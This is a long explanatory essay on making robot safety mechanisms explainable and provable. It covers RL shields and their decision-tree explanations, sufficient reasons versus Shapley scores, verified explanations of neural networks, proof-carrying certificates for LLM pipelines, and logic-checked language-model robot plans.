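A computer can calculate risk by working backwards from the states in which the robot has already broken the rule, which have risk 1. The shield allows an action if the action's risk is at most ε, a threshold the user sets.

Let ε be 0.1, and suppose the arm is approaching the worker's hand with two actions available.

| Action | Possible next states | Risk | Shield |
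|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | risk 0.2 with probability 0.9; risk 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 | blocks |
| Brake | risk 0 with probability 0.95; risk 0.2 with probability 0.05 | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | allows |

The risk of the current state is the lower of the two values, 0.01, because the arm can always brake. The calculation for the previous step uses this value.

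A threshold of 0.1 limits the risk of a single action, assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. It doesn't guarantee that the worker will get through her shift unharmed with a probability of at least 90%, because the robot may well take another allowed risk later. Suppose that reaching past the worker breaks the rule with probability 0.05 and otherwise leads back to a state with no risk. The shield allows this every time, but a robot that does it 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of breaking the rule at least once. A threshold of zero avoids this problem because allowed actions can then lead only to states from which the robot can stay safe.

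A shield can remove the forbidden actions before the robot chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls these a pre-shield and a post-shield and notes that engineers can derive both from the same calculation. A post-shield leaves a record of what the robot was going to do, which a pre-shield normally does not, so an engineer can count how often the learned policy would have chosen a forbidden action.

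### Turning a shield into trees

The proof behind a shield may be sound but of little use for understanding a particular decision. The shield is usually a table that lists the allowed actions for each state. In the largest example Rieder and colleagues tested, the table had 232,216 entries. Looking up the current state shows that "keep speed" is forbidden, but not which feature of the situation made it too risky.

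Rieder and colleagues replace the table with decision trees on up to three levels. They start by dividing the states into four classes:

- In a safe state, the risk of every action is at most ε.
- In a critical state, some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it.
- In a dangerous state, every action exceeds the threshold, but the robot has not yet broken the rule. The shield then allows only the action with the lowest risk.
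- In an unsafe state, the robot has already broken the rule.

The bench example is a critical state because the shield allows braking but blocks keeping speed. With the arm and hand exactly as they are, the state would be classed as safe at ε = 0.3 and dangerous at ε = 0.005. An explanation that gives only the class therefore leaves out how much risk the user agreed to.

The Level 1 tree sorts states into these classes. In the paper's running example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. The path through the tree shows that the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. A Level 2 tree covers the states in one leaf of the Level 1 tree and gives the actions allowed in them. Here only braking is allowed, because the distance is below 5 m.

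Level 3 shows what could happen if the vehicle kept its speed. The software assumes that the vehicle takes the blocked action once and then always takes the safest action available. It collects the most probable sequences that end in a violation until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. In the example, the vehicle moves to position 5, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

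A Level 3 tree may not show every way things can go wrong, because the software stops collecting evidence once it has enough. At the bench, keeping speed can lead to an immediate violation with probability 0.1, or to a violation via the state of risk 0.2 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the second route is a single sequence, its probability alone exceeds the threshold, and the tree would leave out the immediate violation. The second route is enough to justify blocking the action, but an engineer looking for hazards would want to see both.

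The Level 1 tree classifies every state in the model correctly, unlike most surrogates for neural networks. It also passes the test of whether the explanation and the guarantee are about the same object, since both are about the shield.

### How small the trees are

Rieder and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes, and each move has a 5% chance of going in another direction. They set the threshold at 0.075. For one position, a Level 3 tree shows why the shield blocks a move north. The sequences in the tree lead into a hole with a total probability of 0.08, which is above the threshold.

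The generated grids ranged from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, with ten of each size and holes on about 15% of the squares. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the tables. The trees were larger when holes covered 20% of the squares, because holes close together make it harder to separate critical from dangerous states.

The Highway environment has a car that must keep 20 m from other vehicles, and TaxiNet has an aircraft that must stay near the centreline while taxiing. In both, the threshold was zero. Rieder and colleagues report these sizes, counting the entries in a table and the nodes in a tree:

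| Environment | Shield as a table | Shield as one tree | Level 1 tree | Average Level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| TaxiNet, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
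| TaxiNet, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the saving comes from using a tree at all. In the three-lane case with variable speed, a single tree is already about 400 times smaller than the table. Dividing it into levels helps a lot there, since a Level 1 tree and an average Level 2 tree together have about 102 nodes instead of 555. But in three of the six cases the two levels together have slightly more nodes than the single tree. (The appendix also gives somewhat different sizes for the largest case, just under 70 nodes for Level 1 and an average of 36 for Level 2.)

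The number of nodes is only a rough measure of how easy an explanation is to understand, because a person reads one path through a tree, and a short path can still contain an obscure condition. Rieder and colleagues haven't tested the trees on people and name a user study as future work.

### Where the trees fall short

Small trees depend on well-chosen conditions. The software can always compare a single variable with a number, but the researchers supplied many of the useful conditions, such as the distance left before the car would violate the rule if it accelerated. In the largest case, they found that a further condition for some special situations would shrink the tree drastically, but writing it takes more knowledge of the environment. They hope to automate this step, but for now someone has to know roughly what a good explanation looks like before the software can produce it.

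The training runs illustrate that the guarantees are conditional. In the three-lane case with variable speed, the shield should have allowed no risk, but the car crashed a few times during training. Rieder and colleagues attribute this to a world model that was not completely accurate. The trees don't help here because they match the shield exactly, including its mistakes. Someone who asked about the last action before a crash would have received a correct account of why the shield allowed it, with no hint that the model was wrong.

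This was a simulated motorway whose rules the researchers could look up. A workshop is much harder to model. If each of an arm's six joints can take 20 positions, the arm alone has 20^6 = 64 million states, without counting its speed or the worker. Shields often use a simpler model with only the features that matter for safety, but somebody has to choose those features.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) see the lack of accessible software as the main obstacle to using shields. Their Python library connects shield computation to a standard reinforcement learning toolkit, and they supply finished models for a family of grid worlds. This should help researchers try the method, but for a collaborative robot, the lack of a model of the worker seems to be the bigger problem.

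### Whether this was the first such framework

Rieder and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, their framework is the first to combine explainability with formal safety guarantees for reinforcement learning. Taken literally, this is wrong, and their paper cites two of the counterexamples.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained decision trees to imitate neural networks and then proved properties of the trees. One tree provably never loses a toy version of Pong, and another provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Each tree performed as well as the network it imitated. They chose trees mainly because trees are easier to verify, but people can also read the policies they verified.

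Ashok, Křetínský and colleagues (2019) come closer still in *SOS*, and Křetínský is also an author of the 2026 paper. In one of their examples, a car follows another at a safe distance. They first calculated which actions were safe in each situation, then used reinforcement learning to find a good choice among them and turned the result into a decision tree. The original list had almost 6 million entries, and the tree had about 2,713 nodes. They cut this to 1,247 nodes by letting the car follow at a slightly greater distance.

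After pruning, the smaller tree is still provably safe because each leaf allows only actions that are safe in every situation it covers. Suppose "brake" and "coast" are both safe in one situation, but only "brake" is safe in another. A leaf that covers both situations allows only "brake". The car loses some freedom and perhaps some performance, but pruning never adds an unsafe action.

Ashok and colleagues also describe their trees as more understandable than the lists. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) turned shields themselves into trees to save memory, making them one to two orders of magnitude smaller. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) merges neighbouring situations that have the same allowed actions. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) claims "verifiable and interpretable guarantees" for deep reinforcement learning.

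A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. When a robot refuses to do something, a worker would want a short answer with more detail on request, and none of these earlier works seems to offer that. A tree with 2,713 nodes is too large to serve as a short answer.

### The policy behind the shield

The trees explain why the shield allows braking and blocks keeping speed. They don't explain why the robot picks one of several allowed actions, because that choice comes from the learned policy, which stays as opaque as before. Rieder and colleagues present this as a strength, because the robot keeps a policy that performs well. That is reasonable for safety alone, but it doesn't help a worker who wants to know why the arm keeps choosing the most awkward of several safe routes.

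An alternative is to make the policy itself readable and prove that it is safe. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does this with decision trees. Its software calculates every state that a policy could reach, and if some of them break the rule, it resumes training from the situations that led there. In a pole-balancing task, this raised the average number of steps proven safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. In a second task, where a car must climb out of a valley, it turned an unsafe policy into a provably successful one in 53 of 60 runs.

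König and colleagues also found that good average performance is weak evidence of safety, even on a problem as simple as pole balancing. None of the policies with near-perfect scores was proven safe for all 200 steps, and one was proven safe for only 27. That policy may still be safe after step 27, because the method overestimates the set of reachable states. A collaborative arm is far more complex, so a fully verified policy for one is still a distant prospect.

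One can also explain the learned policy without a safety proof. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) draws a policy as a graph of typical situations and actions, and labels each situation with an estimated risk. The same estimate triggers a shield. But a neural network learns the estimate from experience, so the system has no model from which to derive a guarantee.

Shefin and colleagues measured how closely the risks in the graph matched the values for the agent itself. For five agents, the error ranged from 33.2% to 62.8%, although they give a figure of less than 33.5% in their introduction. The graph also predicted the agent's action correctly in at most 63.4% of cases.

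They tested their explanations on 270 participants. For agents with a safety mechanism, participants who saw the full explanation answered 77.4% of questions about the agent's behaviour correctly, compared with 73.7% for those who saw an older kind of graph without risk estimates. For agents without a safety mechanism, both groups scored 60.37%. Adding risk estimates to an explanation may therefore help people less than expected, and there is no particular reason to assume that Rieder and colleagues' trees would do better until somebody tests them.

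### Why this plan and not that one

People often ask why a robot did one thing instead of another. A Level 3 tree explains this for a single blocked action, but a worker may be puzzled by a whole plan. For example, she may want to know why a robot put a blade away before handing over a screwdriver, rather than after.

The doctoral thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) develops a method for answering such questions. A hybrid system combines continuous change, such as the movement of an arm, with discrete steps, such as opening a gripper. The software uses the worker's question to change the model so that every valid plan must do what she suggests. A planner then looks for a plan in the changed model, and the explanation is the difference between this plan and the original. It might show that her order takes 19 seconds instead of 14 because the arm has to go around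 the blade.

The method handles eight kinds of question. A user can ask for an action to be replaced with another, left out, done less often, done in a different order, or done before or after a certain time. The user can also ask whether the plan could take less time or fewer steps.

If the planner returns a slow version of the worker's suggestion, the comparison makes the robot's own plan look better than it is. Sarwar's software reduces this problem by repeatedly changing the model to make the planner search for a better alternative. It stops at the best one the planner can find, though a faster one could still exist.

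When the planner finds no plan for her suggestion, one may still exist, because planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. Sarwar therefore adds a separate calculation that can prove that no plan exists within a stated bound. This proof makes "there is no such plan" a guarantee about the model rather than a guess.

A worker would probably also want to know what makes her suggestion impossible. Sarwar uses irreducible infeasible sets to explain this, which are sets of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one were removed. Suppose she asks the arm to reach a tray within 3 seconds. The tray is 1 m away, and the arm may not move faster than 0.25 m/s near people, so it can cover only 0.75 m in that time. The deadline, the distance and the speed limit form such a set.

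This comes close to explaining the "if" part of a guarantee, because it lists the assumptions behind the result in a form the worker can check. If she moved the tray closer an hour ago, she can see at once that the listed distance is out of date.

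## Proving that an explanation is true of the model

Sarwar's infeasible sets explain a planner's answer by listing constraints that force it, none of which can be dropped. Software can similarly search for a set of input values that forces a trained network's output, and prove that it does. The proof establishes whether the explanation is faithful for that one output, which feature scores and surrogates do not establish.

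### Sufficient reasons

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), Shih, Choi and Darwiche asked which of a classifier's inputs, once fixed, make all the others irrelevant to its decision. Logicians have several names for such a set, including prime-implicant explanation and abductive explanation. Darwiche and Hirth introduced the name "sufficient reason" and proved in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) that every decision has at least one.

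Let f be the model, x its current input, and Ω the set of alternative inputs under consideration. A set X of input features is sufficient if, for every x′ in Ω,

x′_i = x_i for all i in X  ⇒  f(x′) = f(x).

A sufficient set X is a sufficient reason if removing any one of its members would make it insufficient. The hand predictor outputs a movement, so requiring exactly the same output would be too strict. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible definition, in which f(x′) only has to satisfy a chosen property P. For the predictor, P could be that the hand's forecast position changes by less than 5 cm.

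In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) separately trained four small neural networks to predict a US House member's party from 16 votes. They then explained each network's prediction for the same voting record. Each explanation was a set of three to five votes. As long as those votes stay the same, the network's prediction stays the same, however the member voted on the others. The explanations differ because the networks do, and each is true only of its own network.

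### Finding one by deletion

Ignatiev and colleagues start with every input fixed. They then free one input at a time and use a solver to check whether the output can now change. If it can, they fix that input again; otherwise they leave it free. The inputs still fixed after one pass form a sufficient reason.

Take the toy robot that stops if (near AND moving) OR fault, with near = 1, moving = 1 and fault = 0:

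1. Free near. With moving = 1 and fault = 0, the robot keeps going if near = 0, so near has to stay fixed.
2. Free moving. With near = 1 and fault = 0, the robot keeps going if moving = 0, so moving has to stay fixed too.
3. Free fault. With near = 1 and moving = 1, the robot stops either way, so fault can stay free.

The result is {near, moving}, which is the only sufficient reason here.

If fault were also 1, there would be two explanations, and the order of deletion would decide which one the software finds. Deleting near first gives {fault}, and deleting fault first gives {near, moving}. Both are correct, but an engineer who saw only {near, moving} wouldn't learn that the sensors were broken.

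This case also shows why the software can't test each input separately and free every one that passes. Any one of the three inputs can vary without changing the output, but if all three vary, the robot may keep going.

To use this method on a neural network, the solver needs the network in the form of constraints. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum a of its inputs and outputs a if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues write this as

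a = y − s, with y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and either y = 0 or s = 0,

where y is the neuron's output. If a is 3, then y = 3 and s = 0. If a is −3, then y = 0 and s = 3. The solver looks for an input that keeps the fixed values but changes the network's output, and its failure to find one counts as a proof only if it has covered every possibility. Each neuron adds an either-or choice, so even 20 neurons allow up to 2^20 combinations, about a million. Good solvers can skip most of them, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially.

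A sufficient reason has no unnecessary parts, but a different one may be smaller. Finding the smallest can take exponentially many solver calls. Ignatiev and colleagues found that the smallest explanations were usually only slightly smaller and took much longer to compute, so they doubt the extra effort is worthwhile.

Finding one sufficient reason is computationally hard in general but easy for a decision tree, according to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023). This is another reason to follow Rudin's advice about the part of the robot that decides when to brake.

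### The dispute over Shapley values

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls an input relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. By this definition, fault is irrelevant to the toy robot's stop, although its Shapley score is −5/24. The paper argues that such scores mislead people about which inputs matter.

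The opposite error can also happen. One of their example rules has three inputs and would suit a robot with a camera and a pressure mat. If the camera works, the robot stops when the camera detects a person. If the camera is broken, the robot stops when somebody is standing on the mat. With all combinations of inputs equally likely, their formula gives these scores:

| Situation | Robot | Sufficient reasons | Shapley scores |
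|---|---|---|---|
| Camera works, person detected, mat pressed | stops | {camera works, person detected} and {person detected, mat pressed} | camera works 0; person detected 3/8; mat pressed 1/8 |
| Camera works, nobody detected, mat pressed | keeps moving | {camera works, nobody detected} | camera works −1/4; nobody detected −3/8; mat pressed 1/8 |

In the first situation, the fact that the camera works has a score of exactly zero, although it belongs to a sufficient reason. Knowing that the camera works makes a stop more likely if we already know that it detects a person, and less likely if we know only that the mat is pressed, and these two effects cancel out. In the second situation, the mat is irrelevant but has a positive score.

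Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the output of the SHAP software with exact Shapley values, and the two rankings of the inputs almost never matched. This is a separate problem, since a better approximation would fix it but leave the table unchanged.

Scores and sufficient reasons have different purposes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) treats finding inputs that are enough to preserve or change the output and measuring how much each input contributes as separate tasks. The mat's score of 1/8 correctly measures its contribution, because a pressed mat makes a stop more likely on average. An engineer could find the score useful, since it points to evidence for stopping that the robot ignored.

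Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated this reply and say that the scores are misleading even as a ranking of importance if irrelevant inputs can rank highest. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they go further and call any tool based on these values fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong, because "importance" has no single meaning and an average effect is a reasonable one. But they are right that people can misread the scores. Someone who sees a zero will probably conclude that the input played no part in the decision, and the table shows this can be false.

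*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reached a similar conclusion earlier, without using the concept of sufficient reasons. It advises against Shapley-value-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

One possible repair is to change the function v in the Shapley formula. If v(S) is 1 when the inputs in S are sufficient and 0 otherwise, then near and moving each get 1/2 in the stopping example, and fault gets 0. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) recommends choosing v to suit the quantity one wants to explain. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics propose a new definition of SHAP scores meant to overcome the problems they had reported. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still objects to the usual scores for their lack of rigour.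 A repaired score takes more work to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so a score that respects relevance can't be computed quickly in general.

Another objection is that all the counterexamples are tiny. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that nobody can realistically compute exact Shapley values for complex classifiers. This is a fair defence of using small examples, but it also means nobody knows how often the errors occur in a large network.

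### A true reason for an unsafe decision

The second row of the table is also worrying because the robot keeps moving while somebody is standing on the mat. Suppose the worker is behind a stack of boxes where the camera can't see her. The arm may hit her even though the sufficient reason {camera works, nobody detected} is still correct and a solver can prove it.

An explanation meets the definition if the output stays the same, even when that output is wrong. A short explanation can also be a bad sign. If two readings are enough to keep the arm moving, the robot will ignore every other sensor whenever it has those two readings.

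The explanation would still be useful to an inspector, who would see that the mat is missing from it and could ask why the designers let the camera overrule the mat. She couldn't conclude from a heat map that the camera overruled the mat, because a heat map may leave out an input that the model used. To find out whether the robot ever ignores a pressed mat, though, she should check the rule "if the mat is pressed, stop" directly. A solver would find the situation in the table as a counterexample without needing an explanation first.

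When the output is the safe action, proving that the explanation is true of the model also proves a small safety guarantee. For the toy robot, {near, moving} guarantees a stop whatever the value of fault. With the flexible definition, an engineer can choose P as a safety condition on the output, such as "the commanded speed is at most 0.1 m/s". The sufficient reason then lists the readings that guarantee this speed limit. The guarantee still assumes that the readings are correct, and it applies only to the alternatives in Ω.

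### How large the networks can be

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues explained networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that distinguished two handwritten digits. Each image from the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and computing an explanation took 53 seconds on average. The average explanation contained 64% of the pixels, too many for a useful summary. For a picture of a 1, the explanation was the bottom part of the image, because the software had started deleting pixels at the top. Ignatiev and colleagues admit that this is logically correct but gives a person no reasonable hint of why the network classified the image as a 1.

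Later methods usually let the free inputs vary only within a distance ε of their actual values. VeriX, which Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett presented in 2023, became the standard comparison for this kind of explanation. It runs one solver query per input. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) found that VeriX's run time rose steeply with image size, using images of digits from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels and a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The successor VeriX+ (2024) saves time by testing inputs in batches and halving any batch that fails.

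De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) write in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that exact explanations remain difficult for networks with more than tens of nonlinear neurons or with many inputs. Their tool, FaVeX, works on a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, but partly because it changes what counts as an explanation.

The problem is what to do when the solver runs out of time. The usual method keeps the pixel in the explanation, just in case. For one digit, with ε = 0.25, the result covered so much of the image that De Palma and colleagues considered it too coarse to be useful. FaVeX instead sorts the pixels into three groups:

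- Invariants can vary together without changing the output, as long as the other pixels stay fixed.
- Counterfactuals are pixels for which the solver found a change that alters the output.
- Unknowns are pixels for which the solver ran out of time.

The counterfactuals covered only a small part of the image and indicated how to turn the digit into another. They are more informative than a large block of pixels but weaker than an exact sufficient reason, because some of the unknowns may not be needed. De Palma and colleagues also used networks produced by certified training, which makes robustness easier to prove. Proving it for an ordinary network of the same size could be much harder.

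Boumazouza and colleagues avoid the one-by-one search by calculating how much each input could reduce the chosen class's lead over its rivals. Suppose this lead is at least 1.0 when all inputs are fixed, and freeing inputs A, B and C could reduce it by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The software can free A and B together, because their total of 0.7 is less than 1.0, but it can't free all three, because their total is 1.2. Finding the largest group whose total stays below the lead is a knapsack problem, like packing as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit.

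Because these numbers are upper bounds on the damage, the resulting explanation is always sufficient but may contain unnecessary inputs. Boumazouza and colleagues estimate how many inputs are unnecessary by searching for counterexamples and, if needed, running VeriX+ on what remains. They report smaller explanations and shorter run times than with VeriX+ alone. They also report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet (a deep image classifier) on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

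Run times are still long for a robot. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified version of the network and refines it only where necessary. This reduced computation time by 41% for handwritten digits, 36% for CIFAR-10 and 56% for traffic signs, compared with the standard method. To compare explanation sizes, the researchers set time limits of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 seconds (almost three hours) for traffic signs.

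The collaborative arm has at most 0.2 seconds to sense the hand and stop, so engineers could use these methods to study recorded incidents but not to explain a movement as it happens. The hand predictor has an advantage over an image classifier because it has only 60 input numbers, so explaining it takes at most 60 questions. But none of the methods above was built for a diffusion model, which runs its network many times and adds random noise. An engineer would have to fix the noise and then prove something about the whole chain of runs.

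Choosing ε is also difficult. If it is too small, the explanation gives little information about other reaches. If it is large, Ω contains poses that no human arm can take, and the explanation may include a joint angle only to rule out one of those poses. LIME has a similar weakness, but here the explanation remains true and only becomes longer than necessary.

### Transformers

Most language-model planners are transformers, networks that use attention to set how much each word draws on the others. Attention is hard for the solvers described above. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input, so a solver can treat it as many linear problems. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes some of them through an exponential function, so it doesn't split into linear problems.

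In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. They then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out.

The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. For inputs of four numbers between 0 and 63, this takes 64^4 runs, or about 16.8 million. If we know that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, we can check these two steps separately with far fewer calculations. This second proof has to allow for every way the real weights deviate from that description, so a wrong or vague description gives a poor bound.

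One way to test an explanation of a model is to use it in a proof about the model, then measure the proof's length and the tightness of its bound. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors in the weights with no apparent structure. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which these errors all add up, even if they mostly cancel out in practice.

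*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues), a successor from the same year, applied the idea to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two reorderings of five objects. Its proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Those networks aren't transformers, and both tasks are tiny compared with planning in a workshop.

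Unlike a sufficient reason, a bound on accuracy covers all inputs at once, which is an advantage for certification. But it doesn't show which inputs the errors fall on, so a planner with a proven accuracy of 95% could still make all its mistakes on tasks that involve knives.

### Proving something about a substitute

If the network is too large for a proof, one can extract a decision tree from it and verify the tree. Bastani and colleagues did this in 2018 with VIPER, the method behind their provably safe Pong player. The tree plays the game, and the network provides its own choice of action for every situation the tree reaches. The software then retrains the tree on these choices, with more weight on situations where a wrong action would do more harm. The tree becomes a good player, but it may still disagree with the network in situations where the choice of action seems to matter little.

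The disagreement is harmless if the tree runs on the robot, because engineers can then discard the network and the proof covers the deployed policy. If the network stays in control, the proof does not cover the deployed policy. Boumazouza and colleagues make the same point about sufficient reasons. When researchers compute them on a surrogate, the guarantee may not hold for the original model.

It can carry over if there is a limit on the error. Let f be the network and g the surrogate, both of which forecast the smallest distance between the arm and the hand. If |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every input x in some region, and g(x) ≥ m there, then

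f(x) ≥ m − δ.

With m = 0.9 m and δ = 0.1 m, the network's forecast is at least 0.8 m. The limit has to hold for every input, not just on average or for all recorded reaches, so proving it still requires verifying the network. This is worthwhile only if the comparison with g is easier to prove than the original property. Small numerical errors don't apply to a choice between "stop" and "go", so in that case the two models have to agree everywhere in the region.

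*Bootstrapping Trust in ML4Nets Solutions with Hybrid Explainability*, by Elfandi, Sagalyn and colleagues, shows how much a surrogate can differ from its original even when their accuracy is similar. A decision tree is supposed to explain the labels a neural network gives to internet measurements, which are either congested or normal. On 1,000 measurements that the researchers labelled by hand, the tree was right 83% of the time and the neural network 88%. The published precision and recall imply that the neural network reported congestion 555 times and the tree only 303 times, so the two disagreed on at least 252 measurements.

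Elfandi and colleagues then corrected the tree using explanations for individual measurements, and its accuracy rose to 99.5%. The corrected tree is still a poor account of the neural network, because the tree makes 5 errors and the network makes 119, so they must disagree at least 114 times. A proof about the corrected tree would apply to a better classifier than the one in use, so the sensible response would be to deploy the tree.

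### Turning a heat map into logical facts

A third route leaves the model unchanged and translates a post-hoc explanation into logic that a reasoning program can use. In *Bridging Explanations and Logics*, Schuler, Scotti and colleagues from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Politecnico di Milano propose using a multimodal language model (one that accepts images as well as text) to do the translation.

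In one example, a classifier labels a photograph as a cat, and the explanation method GradCAM produces a heat map that highlights the ears. A language model turns the map into the fact that pointy ears are highlighted, with probability 0.95. A knowledge base contains the fact that cats have pointy ears, with probability 0.9. A rule states that a feature explains an animal if the feature is highlighted and the animal has it. A reasoning program multiplies the two probabilities and concludes, with probability 0.855, that pointy ears explain "cat".

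The calculation is valid, but 0.855 is not the probability that the classifier used the shape of the ears. The map only marks a region, and the classifier may have responded to the fur or the background in it. "Pointy ears" is the translator's interpretation. The other fact is about cats in general and would be the same for any classifier. A network that recognised cats by a strange detail near the ears could therefore get the same explanation, and the logic would make its behaviour look more sensible than it was.

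The translation also drops information. A heat map doesn't show whether two regions mattered only in combination, and the list of facts can't restore this or correct a map that was unfaithful to the model.

Schuler and colleagues present no experiments. They acknowledge that the language model may invent facts that lead to unsound conclusions, and they want to develop ways to validate its output. One simple check would be to test a prediction made from the translated explanation. If pointy ears explain the label, then replacing them with round ears in the picture should make "cat" less likely, and running the classifier once on the edited picture would show whether it does.

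For the bench, the translator might describe a heat map from the robot's vision model as highlighting a knife. The reasoning program could then correctly conclude that the robot slowed down because knives are dangerous near people. Every step after the translation would still be valid even if the object was a steel ruler or the model had reacted to a reflection on it.

### Certificates around a language model

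*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) verifies the steps around a large language model, on the premise that little can be proved about the model itself. The model proposes an action in a fixed format. A small program checks the conditions that must hold before the action can run, then permits or blocks it. Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof, confirms that the sequence of permitted actions satisfies the stated conditions. Each certificate comes with a list of its assumptions. For example, one type assumes that another model has correctly judged whether a document supports a claim.

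Such a certificate shows which rule allowed an action and which assumptions the rule needed, but not why the model proposed the action. The list of assumptions is its best feature, since an inspector can check each assumption or reject the certificate because of it.

Koomullil tested the action checks in a simulated file system by inserting unsafe actions. The checks blocked 67% of them, short of the 95% target set in advance, while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28%. The checks blocked no legitimate deletions. A separate check for answers that contradict their sources caught every inserted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers, but only after several revisions of the test protocol. These are early results from a single author at a company, on benchmarks that don't involve robots.

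The proofs were not at fault for the missing third. Those unsafe actions got through because they satisfied all the written conditions, which were incomplete. Koomullil argues that developers can tell from the record of each failure which condition to extend. This is plausible in a file system, where a mistake in a test does no harm. But a robot with the condition "hand over a tool only when the worker's hand is open" could pass the worker a knife blade first, and the handover would still have a valid certificate.

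## Robots that plan with language models and check the plan by logic

Koomullil's action checks guarded a simulated file system. Other researchers have built similar checks for robots whose plans come from a language model. The closest to Khan and colleagues' proposal is the Verifiable Iterative Refinement Framework (VIRF), which Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*. When VIRF rejects a plan, it produces an explanation from the logic behind the rejection, and the language model uses this explanation to repair the plan.

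### Heating soup in a metal pot

Suppose someone asks a household robot to heat some soup in the microwave, and the soup is in a metal pot. The robot first needs facts about the kitchen that logical rules can work on. Turning sensor data into such facts is called symbol grounding. VIRF does this in three stages with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model first lists the objects in the whole image, then records each object's material and state from a cropped image, and finally records how the objects are arranged. The result is a list of facts, such as "the pot is on the counter" and "the pot is made of metal".

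The planner, a language model, then proposes to pick up the pot, open the microwave, put the pot inside and switch the microwave on.

A separate checker tests this plan against an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations together with rules about them. One rule defines unsafe use of a microwave m:

Unsafe(m) ⇔ Microwave(m) ∧ On(m) ∧ ∃x [ In(x, m) ∧ Metal(x) ]

In words, a microwave is in an unsafe state if it is on and something made of metal is inside it. The checker applies the planned actions one at a time to a copy of the facts. After each action it runs a reasoner, a program that derives whatever follows logically from the facts and rules. The first three actions lead to no unsafe state. After the fourth, the microwave is on and a metal pot is inside, so the checker rejects the plan. It would reject the plan even if the camera had not detected the pot's material,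 because the ontology also contains a general rule that pots are metal.

The software then collects the smallest set of facts that led to the rejection and inserts them into a report in ordinary language. The report names the failed step, the rule, the facts and a possible correction. In Wu and colleagues' example, the planner changes the plan so that the robot pours the soup into a glass bowl and heats that instead. The checker finds nothing unsafe in the new plan.

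The facts in the report are much like a sufficient reason for the checker's verdict, but not for the planner's choice. If any of them were false, this rule would no longer reject the plan. In the example, the planner also writes that it needs a non-metal container. We can't tell whether this is the real reason for the new plan, but safety doesn't depend on it because the checker also tests the new plan.

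The checker can return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". If it returns "unknown", the robot asks the user for the missing fact. Wu and colleagues chose a logic that treats missing facts as unknown, which is better for a robot with imperfect cameras than treating them as false, as many databases do. Such a database would count a bowl with no listed material as not metal.

This protects the user less than it may seem, because in the detailed procedure the checker returns "safe" whenever the reasoner can't derive an unsafe state. It therefore flags an unknown material only if someone has written a rule about unknown materials, as the researchers did for the microwave. They acknowledge that without a suitable rule, their system wouldn't rule out putting a cat in a microwave.

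### What the explanation adds

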